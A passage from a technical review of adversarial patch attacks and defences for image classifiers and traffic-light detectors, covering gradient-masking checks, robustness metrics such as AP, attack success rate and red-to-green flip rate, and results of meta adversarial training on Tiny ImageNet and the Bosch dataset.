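All nine defences dealt with faint noise made for individual images, so these figures don't measure how well any particular patch defence works. But the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list also apply to patches. An attack with one step should not beat one with many, an attack without gradients should not beat one with them, and random search should not succeed where a gradient search fails. Giving the attacker more freedom should increase the damage, and unlimited freedom should defeat any model. A patch that covers the entire image should therefore reduce a classifier to guessing, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack.

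Masking can also arise by accident. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that weak adversarial training can teach a model to resist a one-step attack by changing the gradient near each image so that following it doesn't help the attacker. This is a reason to suspect masking in any defence that trains against a single quick step, as universal adversarial training does.

Metzen and colleagues checked for gradient masking with Patch-RS, the patch version of a method that *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced. Patch-RS uses only the model's output scores and never computes a gradient, so a masked gradient can't misdirect the search. It proposes a random change and keeps it only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. The proposed changes get smaller as the attack goes on, much as the step size does in S-PGD.

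Against Patch-RS, the classifier's accuracy was 0.05 with no defence, 0.27 with universal adversarial training, and 0.57 with meta adversarial training. The strongest gradient-based attack lowered accuracy with meta adversarial training slightly further, to 0.53. Gradient-based attacks normally lower accuracy more than Patch-RS does, so Metzen and colleagues take this as evidence that their method's good results do not come from gradient masking.

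For universal adversarial training, how Patch-RS compares with gradient attacks depends on which gradient attack is used. The model scored 0.27 under Patch-RS, which is well above the 0.09 under the full suite, as expected, but well below the 0.41 under random-start S-PGD. If Metzen and colleagues had run only random starts, the Patch-RS result would have been a clear warning that S-PGD was missing stronger patches. Gradient masking is probably not the whole explanation, because S-PGD followed the same model's gradients successfully when it started from a real image. The gradients were useful in some regions but did not lead to strong patches in others.

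Random search can also beat gradient-based attacks when there is no gradient masking. Croce and colleagues let attackers change any 50 pixels of a photograph, and their random search left a standard, undefended network wrong on 98.2% of images, compared with 87.0% for the best gradient-based attack. They attribute the difference to the constraint, because choosing whether to change each pixel is a yes-or-no decision, which gradient-based methods handle badly. Whatever the cause, the lower accuracy is the one to report. Metzen and colleagues give Patch-RS results only for classifiers, so their evidence against masking in the traffic-light detectors is weaker.

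### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye and colleagues add that an adaptive attack must be designed after the defence is complete, so any later change to the defence calls for a new attack. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, such as allowing fewer than several thousand search steps. If an attack on one model takes one second and an equally successful attack on another takes ten, the second model is no more robust than the first.

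By 2020 most researchers accepted this principle but often applied it poorly. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which came with an adaptive test, and got around every one with well-known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient steps through the complete defence and adding complications only when those fail.

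For patch tests, the most useful rule from Tramèr and colleagues is to use a consistent loss, meaning one where any increase brings the attack closer to its goal. One of the thirteen defences they studied had a separate detector for each class, which rejected any image that did not look enough like the class the main network had chosen. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes at once, though it needed to fool only one detector. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one target class at a time and kept the best result, which cut accuracy from 30% to 11%. The standard detector loss is inconsistent if the goal is to hide real lights, because it also rises when the detector reports lights that aren't there. Metzen and colleagues' variant avoids this by leaving out false detections.

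Metzen and colleagues' suite is otherwise a fixed list of attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed list is enough. AutoAttack, an automatic suite, covered four of the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues studied, and only partly broke two that they broke completely. Metzen and colleagues' defence is easier to test than most because their method produces an ordinary network with nothing added, so an attack that uses the network's gradients targets the whole defence. A fixed list is much riskier for a defence that detects or removes patches before the image reaches the network, since the attack must also get past that component.

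Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass many patch defences. Two defences resisted, which they attribute to gradients that are hard to optimise in one and to randomness in the other. Both are typical causes of obfuscated gradients, so a better attack might still break these two defences.

Athalye and colleagues advise testers to pick the most harmful attack for each image and then average the results, as does *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. This common recommendation suits attacks made for individual images. For a universal patch, the tester should instead average each patch's scores over the images and then pick the patch with the lowest average.

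### Checks for a published score

Four questions help in judging whether a score is close to the true worst case, and whether it is fair to compare two models:

- Did every model face an equal search budget? The number of starts, steps and settings should match, because a larger number of attempts tends to produce a lower minimum. The best step size may differ between models, so testers should repeat the whole grid for each one, as Metzen and colleagues did. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier studies of patch defences differed in their parameters, attacks and patch placement, which makes their published scores hard to compare.
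- Did the search converge? Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack noticeably stronger. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled theirs to 200 and added ten random restarts, accuracy fell by only one more point. Metzen and colleagues saw their traffic-light patches settle early, and against one defended detector, searches from different starts ended in similar red and cyan patterns. Agreement between different starts is better evidence than a flat curve from one start, since a search can also settle on a poor patch.
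- Did the testers score the patch on images that played no part in making or choosing it? A patch can fit the images used in the search, and picking the best of a hundred patches on the test images adds to the problem. The score may then be too low to serve as an upper limit for new images. For video, the split should be between drives or places, not between single frames.
- How many times did they repeat the training and the attack? Metzen and colleagues trained each classifier five times with different random seeds but report no such repeats for the detectors. A difference of a few hundredths in mAP between two detectors could therefore be due to chance.

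## The numbers used to report robustness

Once the search has produced its patches, the tester has to reduce thousands of model outputs to a few numbers. For an image classifier, one number usually does the job. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly with the worst patch found:

$$\text{Acc}_{adv} = \min_{\xi \in \mathcal{T}} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\mathcal{F}(x_i,\xi,r_i)) = y_i\big]$$

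Here $f$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of patches the tester tried, $N$ is the number of test images, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every wrong answer counts the same, so a patch that makes the model confuse two breeds of dog lowers accuracy as much as one that makes it mistake a red light for a green one. A detector can also miss objects and report ones that aren't there, so describing its errors takes more than one number.

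### Recall and average precision

Scoring a detector starts with matching its boxes to the real objects. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, state the usual rules. A predicted box is a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and its IoU with the true box exceeds a threshold. Any other predicted box is a false positive (FP), and any real object without a correct box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

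$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Mean recall (mR) is the recall at one fixed confidence threshold, averaged over the classes.

Average precision (AP) takes false detections into account too. The tester sorts all boxes of one class by confidence, goes down the list, and works out the precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ after each box $k$. AP is the area under the resulting curve:

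$$\text{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1}) \, \max_{j \ge k} P_j$$

Interpolation replaces each precision with the highest precision at that point or further down the list. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes.

Suppose a set of scenes contains four real lights of one class, and the detector finds three of them.

| What the detector reports | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four lights, nothing false | 0.75 | 0.75 |
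| The same, plus one false light with the highest confidence | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| The same, plus three false lights with the highest confidence | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| The same, plus one false light with the lowest confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Only two of the four lights, nothing false | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the false light comes first, so the precision after each true one is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Interpolation raises all three values to 3/4, and the area is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, compared with 0.48 without interpolation. With three false lights at the top, the best precision is 3/6 and the area is 0.375.

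The fourth row shows a weakness of AP. A false light ranked last does not lower AP, but if its confidence is above the detector's threshold, the car's software receives it like any other detection.

AP also depends only on the order of the confidences. If a patch lowers the confidence of every real light from 0.9 to 0.35 and no false detection overtakes them, neither AP nor recall at a threshold of 0.3 changes, although the detector is now close to missing every light. *ARMOR* (2026), which describes a defence for detecting cars in aerial images, uses mean confidence on real objects as its main measure and reports AP beside it. Mean confidence reveals such a drop before it causes a miss, but it does not reflect false detections, and confidence scales may differ between detectors.

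### Telling missed, false and mislabelled lights apart

Like Chow and colleagues' results, *BadDet+* (2026) shows that a low mAP is a poor guide to what an attack did. The paper compares two backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training, on three detectors each. Both attacks are meant to make objects disappear. The mAP was below 5% in all six cases, but the share of objects that the attack removed ranged from 29% to 98%.

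The simplest remedy is to count missed objects and false detections separately. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which studies patches against detectors for radar images, reports the false negative rate (1 minus recall) and the number of false positives per image alongside mAP. Its strongest patch made the detector miss 41% of the objects and report about one false object per image. These figures are much easier to translate into a driving risk than mAP.

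*Fluently Lying* (2026) proposes a single index for the difference between losing detections and losing accuracy:

$$\text{QCI} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{mAP}_{adv}}{\text{mAP}_{clean}}\right)\times 100 \; - \; \text{DRR}$$

The detection rate reduction (DRR) is the percentage of detections that the attack removes. In the four-light example, hiding one of the three detected lights lowers both the number of detections and the AP by a third, so the index is 0. Adding one false light at the top of the list lowers AP by 25% but raises the number of detections by 33%, so the index is 58. An index near zero therefore suggests that the patch mainly hides objects, while a high index suggests that the detector still reports many boxes, but the wrong ones.

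None of these numbers isolates the failure that matters most at a junction, a red light that the detector reports as green. Suppose there are four red and four green lights, and the detector finds three of each with no false detections, so that mR and mAP are both 0.75. A patch then turns one of the found red lights into a confident green one. Red recall and red AP fall to 0.50, green recall stays at 0.75, and green AP falls to 0.56 because of the false green. The mR is now about 0.63 and the mAP 0.53. If a different patch instead hides that light and creates an equally confident false green one on a billboard across the street, the scores are the same. The false negative rate, the false positives per image and the QCI (29 in both cases) also match, even though a map of the lights could expose only the second patch's errors.

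To separate the two cases, the tester has to follow each light individually:

$$\text{flip rate}_{\,red \to green} = \frac{\text{lights detected as red without the patch and as green with it}}{\text{lights detected as red without the patch}}$$

A full confusion matrix gives more detail, with a row for each true class, a column for each reported class, and a column for missed lights. The tester also needs a rule for lights that get both a red and a green box, such as counting the more confident box or listing these cases separately.

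*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) comes close to such a measure. It found mAP and mean average recall insufficient for comparing attacks that hide, create or alter products. It therefore added a rate for cases where the original object disappears and the target class appears, but the formula combines two overall rates, which cannot show that both changes happened to the same object. *CIS-BA* (2025), another study of backdoors, reports the share of frames with a misclassified person separately from the share with an undetected person.

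Traffic-light research has not adopted this practice. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the evaluation of SITAR, an earlier attack on Apollo's traffic-light recognition, counted a suppressed detection, a misplaced box and a wrong colour as the same kind of success. They describe the results of their own attack in words and pictures and give no flip rate. With the mobile traffic light, they judged success by eye.

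### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attack achieves its goal. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines it for classifiers as the percentage of attacked images the model gets wrong. This equals 100% minus the accuracy under attack, so it includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The classifier from universal adversarial training was right on 49% of clean images and 9% of attacked ones. The ASR over all images is therefore 91%, but even a blank patch that changed no answers would give an ASR of 51%. If the tester counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack, the ASR is about 82%, assuming the patch never corrected a wrong answer.

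The same choice arises for detectors. If a patch hides one of the three lights found in the four-light example, the detector now misses two of the four real lights, for an ASR of 50%. But it already missed one of those two without the patch. Counting only the three lights it found at first gives an ASR of one in three, or 33%.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, take the second approach. They treat the detector's own output on the clean image as the truth and define

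$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{TP}{TP'}$$

where $TP'$ is the number of objects in that clean output. This isolates the effect of the patch, but a false detection on the clean image then counts as a real object. It also means that every detector gets its own exam. A poor detector that finds only large, nearby lights is scored on those alone, and they may be the hardest to hide. Testers can avoid this by using only objects that all the compared models detect without a patch, or at least by reporting clean recall next to each ASR.

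Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, measure attack success per image in their tests with real clothing. An attack succeeds if no box for a person has both IoU and confidence above 0.5. Because they divide by all test images, a person the detector would have missed in ordinary clothes also counts as a success. Their digital tests include a useful control for this, the AP for people in clothes with a random texture.

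### How thresholds move the score

Zhang and colleagues' rule would count a person detected with a confidence of 0.45 as hidden, but a detection with that confidence would be valid in Metzen and colleagues' traffic-light test, which uses a threshold of 0.3.

The IoU threshold can matter even more. Tests of person detection, including those by Zhang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, commonly use 0.5, while Metzen and colleagues use 0.1. Suppose that, with no patch present, one of the three boxes in the four-light example is slightly misplaced and has an IoU of 0.40. At a threshold of 0.1, recall and AP are both 0.75. At 0.5, the box counts as a false positive and its light as missed. Recall drops to 0.50 and AP to between 0.33 and 0.50, depending on the box's confidence rank.

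A low IoU threshold can also hide damage. A box the size of an average light, 11 by 23 pixels, still has an IoU of 0.12 when it sits 18 pixels too low. Metzen and colleagues would count it as correct, even though most of it covers whatever is under the light, possibly a poster. The low threshold is still reasonable for traffic lights, because the car needs the colour of the right light more than its exact outline.

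Cao and colleagues argue that an IoU threshold of 0.5 exaggerates the danger to pedestrians. A patch may split one good box into several partial ones, or shrink it to cover only the upper body. Each of these boxes then counts as a false positive and the person counts as missed, so mAP can fall almost to zero even though the detector still places boxes on everyone. A car would probably still brake if the detector boxed only part of a pedestrian. Their alternative, the practical attack success rate (PASR), counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true one. The attack succeeds on an image if it hides at least one person, and PASR excludes images in which the detector found nobody to begin with.

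PASR applies a stricter test than ASR to each person but a more lenient one to each image, so it can be lower or higher than ASR. For a T-SEA patch optimised on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3, the ASR was 52% and the PASR 36%. For one optimised on YOLOv5 and tested on Faster R-CNN, the ASR was 35% and the PASR 41%. In crowded scenes, a box around one pedestrian may touch a neighbour the detector missed, which makes the attack count as a failure. The rule would need changes to suit traffic lights, because a box that labels a red light as green still touches the light, so mislabelling the light would not count as a success.

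The confidence threshold limits AP because the precision-recall curve ends at the recall reached with the least confident box kept. Suppose a detector finds three of four lights with confidence above 0.3 and the fourth with confidence 0.2, and reports nothing false. Its AP is 1.0 with a threshold of 0.001 but 0.75 with a threshold of 0.3. *Fluently Lying* uses a threshold of 0.001 for mAP and 0.25 for counting detections. Metzen and colleagues use a higher threshold for mAP, so their values are not comparable with those from tests that keep nearly every box.

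Training can also shift a model's confidence scores, so the same threshold may be strict for one detector and lax for another. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a certified defence, reports its results at a fixed clean recall instead. Setting each detector's threshold to give the same clean recall would make comparisons of ordinary robustness scores fairer too.

### Scores for finding patches and for proofs

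To measure how well a defence locates patches before removing them, Zheng and colleagues compare the pixels that the defence marks with the pixels that the patch really covers. For image $n$, $TP_n$ is the number of patch pixels marked correctly, $FP_n$ the number of background pixels marked by mistake, and $FN_n$ the number of patch pixels missed. They combine the images in two ways:

$$\text{SmIoU} = \frac{\sum_n TP_n}{\sum_n (TP_n+FP_n+FN_n)} \qquad\quad \text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{TP_n}{TP_n+FP_n+FN_n}$$

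SmIoU pools the pixels from all images, so large patches dominate it, while NmIoU gives each image equal weight. If a defence marks 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel patch in one image and misses a 100-pixel patch in another, with no mistakes elsewhere, SmIoU is 0.89 and NmIoU is 0.45. Neither measures whether the detector finds the real objects afterwards. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the defence that located patches best did not protect the detector best.

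Certified recall is the share of real objects that a defence provably detects whatever pattern the patch carries, as long as the patch's size, shape and position stay within stated limits. It is a lower bound on worst-case recall, while recall under the strongest patch found by a search is an upper bound. If a proof covers one of four lights and the strongest known patch leaves two detected, worst-case recall is between 0.25 and 0.50, provided both figures use the same patch limits and the same rule for a correct box.

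The rules for counting a predicted box as correct often differ. Xiang and colleagues replace IoU with intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that the predicted box covers. A predicted box that contains a light but is ten times as wide and ten times as high has an IoA of 1 but an IoU of only 0.01. Certified recall depends on ordinary performance, because a defence can't certify an object that it misses without a patch. The proof covers only hiding attacks, so for a red light it guarantees a correctly labelled red box but doesn't rule out a green one in the same place.

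For a traffic-light detector, the safety questions match the numbers as follows:

| Safety question | Number to report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the detector still find the light? | Recall for each colour at the threshold used in the car | False lights |
| Does it report lights that aren't there? | False positives per image at the same threshold | Where they appear |
| Does it report red as green? | Red-to-green flip rate | Missed and false lights |
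| How well does it separate lights from everything else overall? | mAP | The type of failure |
| How many lights can no allowed patch hide? | Certified recall | False lights, extra boxes with the wrong colour |

### Comparing two scores

A detector's score under attack reflects both its ordinary quality and the damage from the patch. If one detector's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and another's falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the second loses far less, but the first is still better under attack. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which tests detectors that work on three-dimensional point clouds, divides the attacked mAP by the clean mAP and treats a higher ratio as greater robustness. In this example, the ratios would be 0.67 and 0.90, so the worse detector would rank higher. A passenger's safety depends on the absolute score. The ratio is useful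 for studying the patch's effect, but only when the clean score is reported with it.

Gains from a defence should be interpreted with the same care. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, a defence called PAD raised the average precision of person detection under attack from 22% to 67% on YOLOv2 and from 65% to 76% on YOLOv7. The gain on YOLOv2 was about four times as large, but its final score was still lower than YOLOv7's.

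The ranking of defences can also depend on whether the paper gives the mean or the minimum over attacks. With RetinaNet as the detector, a defence called NutNet had a higher mean than PAD (83% against 81%) but a lower minimum (71% against 79%). Adding weak attacks to the list would raise the mean but could not raise the minimum. However, the minimum depends on a single attack, so chance affects it more.

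Measured robustness varies by chance with the choice of test images and between training runs, and a paper should report both kinds of variation. For recall $p$ measured on $n$ independent lights, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A recall of 0.45 on 200 lights has a standard error of 0.035, so the 95% margin is about 7 percentage points either way. For video, $n$ is closer to the number of encounters than to the number of annotated lights.

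### Frames and encounters

Most scores treat every image as a separate trial, but a driver cares about the whole approach to a junction. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that results for single images and for the whole approach can differ greatly. In the commercial cars they tested, the system commonly remembered a detected sign until the car had passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, a patch has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once.

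If a patch succeeds with probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach is $p^n$, and the chance of making a fake one appear at least once is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a per-frame success rate of 90% and ten moments, these chances are 35% and almost 100%. At 50% per frame, hiding succeeds in about one in a thousand approaches. Frames are not independent in practice, because a patch that works in one usually works in the next, so the actual gap between hiding a sign and faking one is smaller than these formulas suggest. Even so, when Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

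Because a traffic light changes colour, a car cannot rely on an old reading. It can only smooth its readings over a short time, so the length of an error matters more than the number of wrong frames. At 15 frames per second, a ten-second approach has 150 frames. If the detector reports green instead of red in 75 of them, the flip rate per frame is 50% whether the errors alternate with correct readings or come in one block. Smoothing may remove alternating errors, or the output may flicker, but with a single block the detector reports green for five seconds without interruption. A test on video should therefore report the longest run of wrong frames in each approach as well as the flip rate.

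## Training a model against universal patches

Adversarial training needs a strong attack at every step, but each weight update can change which universal patch is strongest. Practical methods differ in how they find a strong patch without running a full search each time.

### Why a fresh search is too slow

For attacks on single images, a few gradient steps usually find a strong perturbation. A universal patch needs a much longer search.

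Metzen and colleagues trained their classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes, and updated the weights after every 128 images. One of the patch searches in their evaluation processes about 160,000 images. Running such a search before every update would make training more than 1,200 times slower, increasing the time from about 11 hours to roughly a year and a half.

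### Earlier shortcuts

The oldest shortcut is to compute a set of universal perturbations in advance and train on those, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with ten. Hayes and Danezis (2018) trained a generative model to produce the perturbations, and Perolat and colleagues (2018) kept adding new ones to a set while the model trained. Metzen and colleagues argue that in all three methods the perturbations change rarely or slowly, so the model can learn to resist those particular ones while staying vulnerable to others.

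*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) proposes computing new perturbations for every batch of training images. Each perturbation has to fool the model only on a group of images from that batch, so the search is much shorter than a search for one that works on all images. In theory, the risk measured this way is at least as high as the risk from a universal perturbation, because an attacker who can change the perturbation between groups is at least as strong as one who can't. But this holds only if the search finds the worst perturbation for each group, and in practice the search runs for only a few steps from a random start and may miss it.

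*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a method that needs less computation because it keeps a single perturbation throughout training. Each iteration takes one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss and one on the perturbation to raise it. A single update barely changes the weights, so the perturbation from the previous iteration should still be close to the most damaging one. The drawback is that the model trains against only one slowly changing pattern.

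Both papers studied noise spread across the whole image. Metzen and colleagues adapted the two methods to patches for their comparison, so a poor result there does not contradict the original findings.

### How meta adversarial training works

Meta adversarial training (MAT) also carries patches over from one update to the next, but it keeps a whole pool of them and improves each one for several steps before training on it. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, the pool held 1,000 patches. Each started as random colours or a shrunken training image, and each received a target class and a step size that stayed fixed for the whole of training. With 200 classes, that makes five patches per class. For every training image, the method then goes through four steps:

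1. Draw a few patches from the pool at random (five in this experiment), paste each onto the image at a random position, and keep the one that causes the highest loss.
2. Improve this patch with $K$ gradient steps on the same image.
3. Update the model's weights on the image with the improved patch, using the correct label.
4. Move the stored patch part of the way towards the improved one and return it to the pool.

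The second step is the same search that an attacker would use, only much shorter. If $\Xi$ is the stored patch, the search starts from $\xi^{(0)} = \Xi$ and repeats

$$\xi^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(\xi^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\xi}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta, \mathcal{F}(x,\xi^{(k)},r), y)\big)\Big)$$

until it reaches $\xi^{(K)}$. This is the version without a target. With a target class, the search replaces the correct label $y$ with the target and steps in the opposite direction, because it has to lower the loss for that class. The fourth step is

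$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi^{(K)}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far the stored patch moves. Suppose a red value in the stored patch is 0.40, the step size is 0.02, and all of the $K = 5$ gradients point upwards. The improved patch has a red value of 0.50, and the model trains on that patch. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the value in the pool rises only to 0.425.

The stored patch moves only a quarter of the way toward each improved patch because the search uses a single image at a single position, which partly tunes the improved patch to that image. Metzen and colleagues accept this bias because the search requires less computation and is less noisy. With partial moves, changes that suit one image tend to cancel out over many images, while changes that help on most images add up. The rule comes from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm normally used to find starting weights from which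 a network can learn a new task quickly. MAT uses it to find starting patches from which a few steps give a strong attack.

With $K = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, each update replaces the stored patch with the result of one gradient step. With a single patch, this procedure is universal adversarial training.

A single patch can also get stuck at a point where no small change improves it. A classifier with 200 classes probably has at least 200 such patches, because each class should have one that pushes images towards it, and gradient steps can't easily lead from one to another. The fixed target classes prevent all the patches in the pool from converging on the same weakness, and the different step sizes let some patches change broadly while others change only in detail.

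### Results on Tiny ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, from scratch for 75 epochs with each method. They used 24-by-24-pixel patches in both training and the attacks. The table gives averages over five training runs. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of their gradient-based attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
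|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Pieces of other images pasted in (CutMix) | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Random-colour patches pasted in | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Shared adversarial training | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Universal adversarial training | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| MAT, full version | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| MAT, pool started from random colours | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| MAT, one search step ($K = 1$) | 0.58 | 0.45 |
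| MAT, first patch drawn instead of the worst of five | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| MAT, no target classes | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| MAT, stored patch moves all the way ($\sigma = 1$) | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The full version of MAT was almost as accurate under the strongest attack as the standard model was on clean images. On clean images, it beat the standard model by 4 percentage points, which Metzen and colleagues attribute to reduced overfitting. Part of this gain may have little to do with adversarial patches, because pasting random colours or pieces of other images into the training images raised clean accuracy by 2 points. Neither of those methods gave any robustness, so training on partly covered images is not enough to protect a model against adversarial patches.

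The gap between 0.09 and 0.53 exaggerates MAT's advantage, because the three older methods trained on patches that started from random colours, while the full version of MAT started from real images. When MAT also started from random colours, its worst-case accuracy was 0.23. That is still more than twice the best older result, but most of the improvement disappears. The published comparison doesn't include universal adversarial training with a patch that starts from a real image, which would be a useful test.

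The step sizes may also have put ordinary adversarial training at a disadvantage. For each image, Metzen and colleagues drew a step size between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so half of the values were below about 0.003. Five steps of that size change a colour by at most 1.6% of its range, so much of the training used patches that were still close to the random noise they started from. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that a better step size might have helped the older methods. But step size can't be the whole explanation, because shared adversarial training used steps of 0.2, large enough to reach any colour, and still scored 0.06.

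Small steps are less of a problem for MAT because the changes accumulate. Over 75 epochs, each of the 1,000 patches received about 7,500 updates on average. Even at the smallest step size, that many updates could move a colour across almost its entire range if they all went in the same direction.

The last five rows of the table show what each part of the method contributes. Starting from real images matters most by a wide margin, followed by using several search steps. The partial move, which is the reason for "meta" in the name, and the target classes each add only 3 points. The version with a single search step still reached 0.45, five times the score of universal adversarial training, which also takes one step at a time. Most of MAT's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping a large pool of patches that started from real images. Metzen and colleagues also found that larger pools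 consistently gave more robust models.

MAT remained more accurate than every other method for all patch sizes below 40 by 40 pixels. A patch of that size covers 39% of the image.

In their separate experiment with universal noise, which used newly trained models, worst-case accuracy was 0.03 with standard training, 0.21 with ordinary adversarial training, 0.17 with universal adversarial training and 0.39 with MAT. The two older adversarial training methods did much better against noise than against patches, which fits the remark in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that ordinary adversarial training is "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations. Training against noise with MAT lowered clean accuracy from 0.55 to 0.48, whereas training against patches had raised it.

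### Training cost

Training the full version of MAT on Tiny ImageNet took about two days, roughly four times as long as standard training. Before each weight update, the method computes the loss five times per image to choose a patch, then the gradient five times to improve it. Metzen and colleagues consider this comparable to the computation needed for ordinary adversarial training, which also takes several search steps per update. Drawing ten patches instead of five did not improve robustness further.

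The pool takes little storage, since a thousand patches of 24 by 24 pixels in three colour channels amount to about 1.7 million numbers. The patches are not needed after training, and the finished model runs as fast as an undefended one, which matters for a detector that has to process every camera frame in a moving car.

### The traffic-light detector

For the traffic-light test, Metzen and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv3 from scratch on the Bosch dataset for 15 epochs. The default version of MAT used a smaller pool of ten patches, which started as random colours. It used three search steps and did not select the worst patch. In a second version, the patches started as crops of the road images. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) and mean recall (mR), and each score under attack is the lowest that any of their attacks produced.

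| Training method | mAP, clean | mAP, attacked | mR, clean | mR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Universal adversarial training | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| MAT, default | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| MAT, pool started from image crops | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| MAT, one search step | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| MAT, one search step and one patch | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

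For the version with one search step, the paper gives a clean recall of 0.40 in its summary and 0.46 in its detailed results. The higher value is more plausible, because a clean recall of 0.40 would mean that the detector found more lights under attack than without a patch.

Most of the gain comes from suppressing false detections of lights, which were probably the standard detector's main problem. If the patches had only made it miss more lights, its mAP should have fallen roughly in proportion to recall, to about 0.32, but it fell to 0.09. MAT with image crops recovered half of the lost recall but raised mAP under attack to 0.38, close to the clean score.

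Pictures of the detections support this reading. With universal adversarial training and the default version of MAT, the detectors found lights that weren't there, on or near the patch. The patches that caused this often looked somewhat like traffic lights, although a person wouldn't mistake them for real ones. In the examples Metzen and colleagues show, the detector trained on image crops found no false lights. A pool that starts from crops of road scenes may contain light-like shapes from the beginning, which would give the detector thousands of chances to learn to tell them from real lights.

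MAT was no better than universal adversarial training at detecting real lights under attack. Universal adversarial training had the highest recall, 0.45, compared with 0.42 and 0.43 for the two main versions of MAT. Without repeated training runs, a difference this small may be due to chance.

A more dangerous failure is reporting a red light only as green, which also lowers recall because the light counts as missed. With MAT, recall fell by only 0.02 to 0.03 under attack, so the patches can't have relabelled many lights this way. However, none of the searches was designed to turn red into green, and recall doesn't change if the detector reports an extra green box beside the correct red one.

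Metzen and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that every part of the method is needed for the best robustness. The drop from 0.35 to 0.27 with a single search step, and to 0.17 with a single patch as well, supports this. But the version with one step and one patch did worse than universal adversarial training, which also uses one of each. One difference is that universal adversarial training had a step size of 0.01, while MAT assigns each patch a random one. A poor step size for one patch matters little in a pool of ten, but with a single patch it affects the whole training run. The 0.17 may therefore reflect an unlucky step size as much as the lack of a pool.

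### Whether printed attacks become harder

Metzen and colleagues expect MAT to make attacks with printed patches much harder. They infer this from their digital results and did not test any printed patches. They argue that a model that withstands the digital attack should also withstand the printed version, which is weaker because the attacker has less control over the pixels.

This is convincing for printed patches that meet the limits of the digital test, but many real posters would not. The patch was always 64 by 64 pixels in training and testing, so the detector may not resist a poster that takes up more of the image as the car approaches. The patch also never covered any part of a light, so the results don't apply to a sticker on the housing.

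The patches were also placed at random, so they landed directly under a light, where Pavlitska and colleagues put theirs, only by chance. Even if the detector failed every time this happened, the average over all positions would hardly change. Running their red-to-green attack on a detector trained with MAT would test the claim much more directly.

The patches in the evaluation also had to work across the whole dataset. A detector can pass that test and still fail against a poster designed for one junction. MAT offers some protection against such posters because it tunes each patch to the current training image before using it, but it takes only three search steps, while an attacker could run thousands.

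The detector also missed more than half of the lights, averaged over the classes, when the image had no patch (mean recall 0.47). If it found none of the rare unlit lights, its recall for red, yellow and green would average about 0.63. A patch can't hide a light that the detector already misses. A better detector would find many small, distant lights too, probably with lower confidence, and those may be easier to hide. The small loss of recall in this experiment may therefore not carry over to a detector good enough to use in a car.

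The experiment supports only the claim that MAT made it much harder to create false lights with a patch of the size used in training, at positions mostly away from the real lights, without lowering clean mAP.

### Where to put the patch during training

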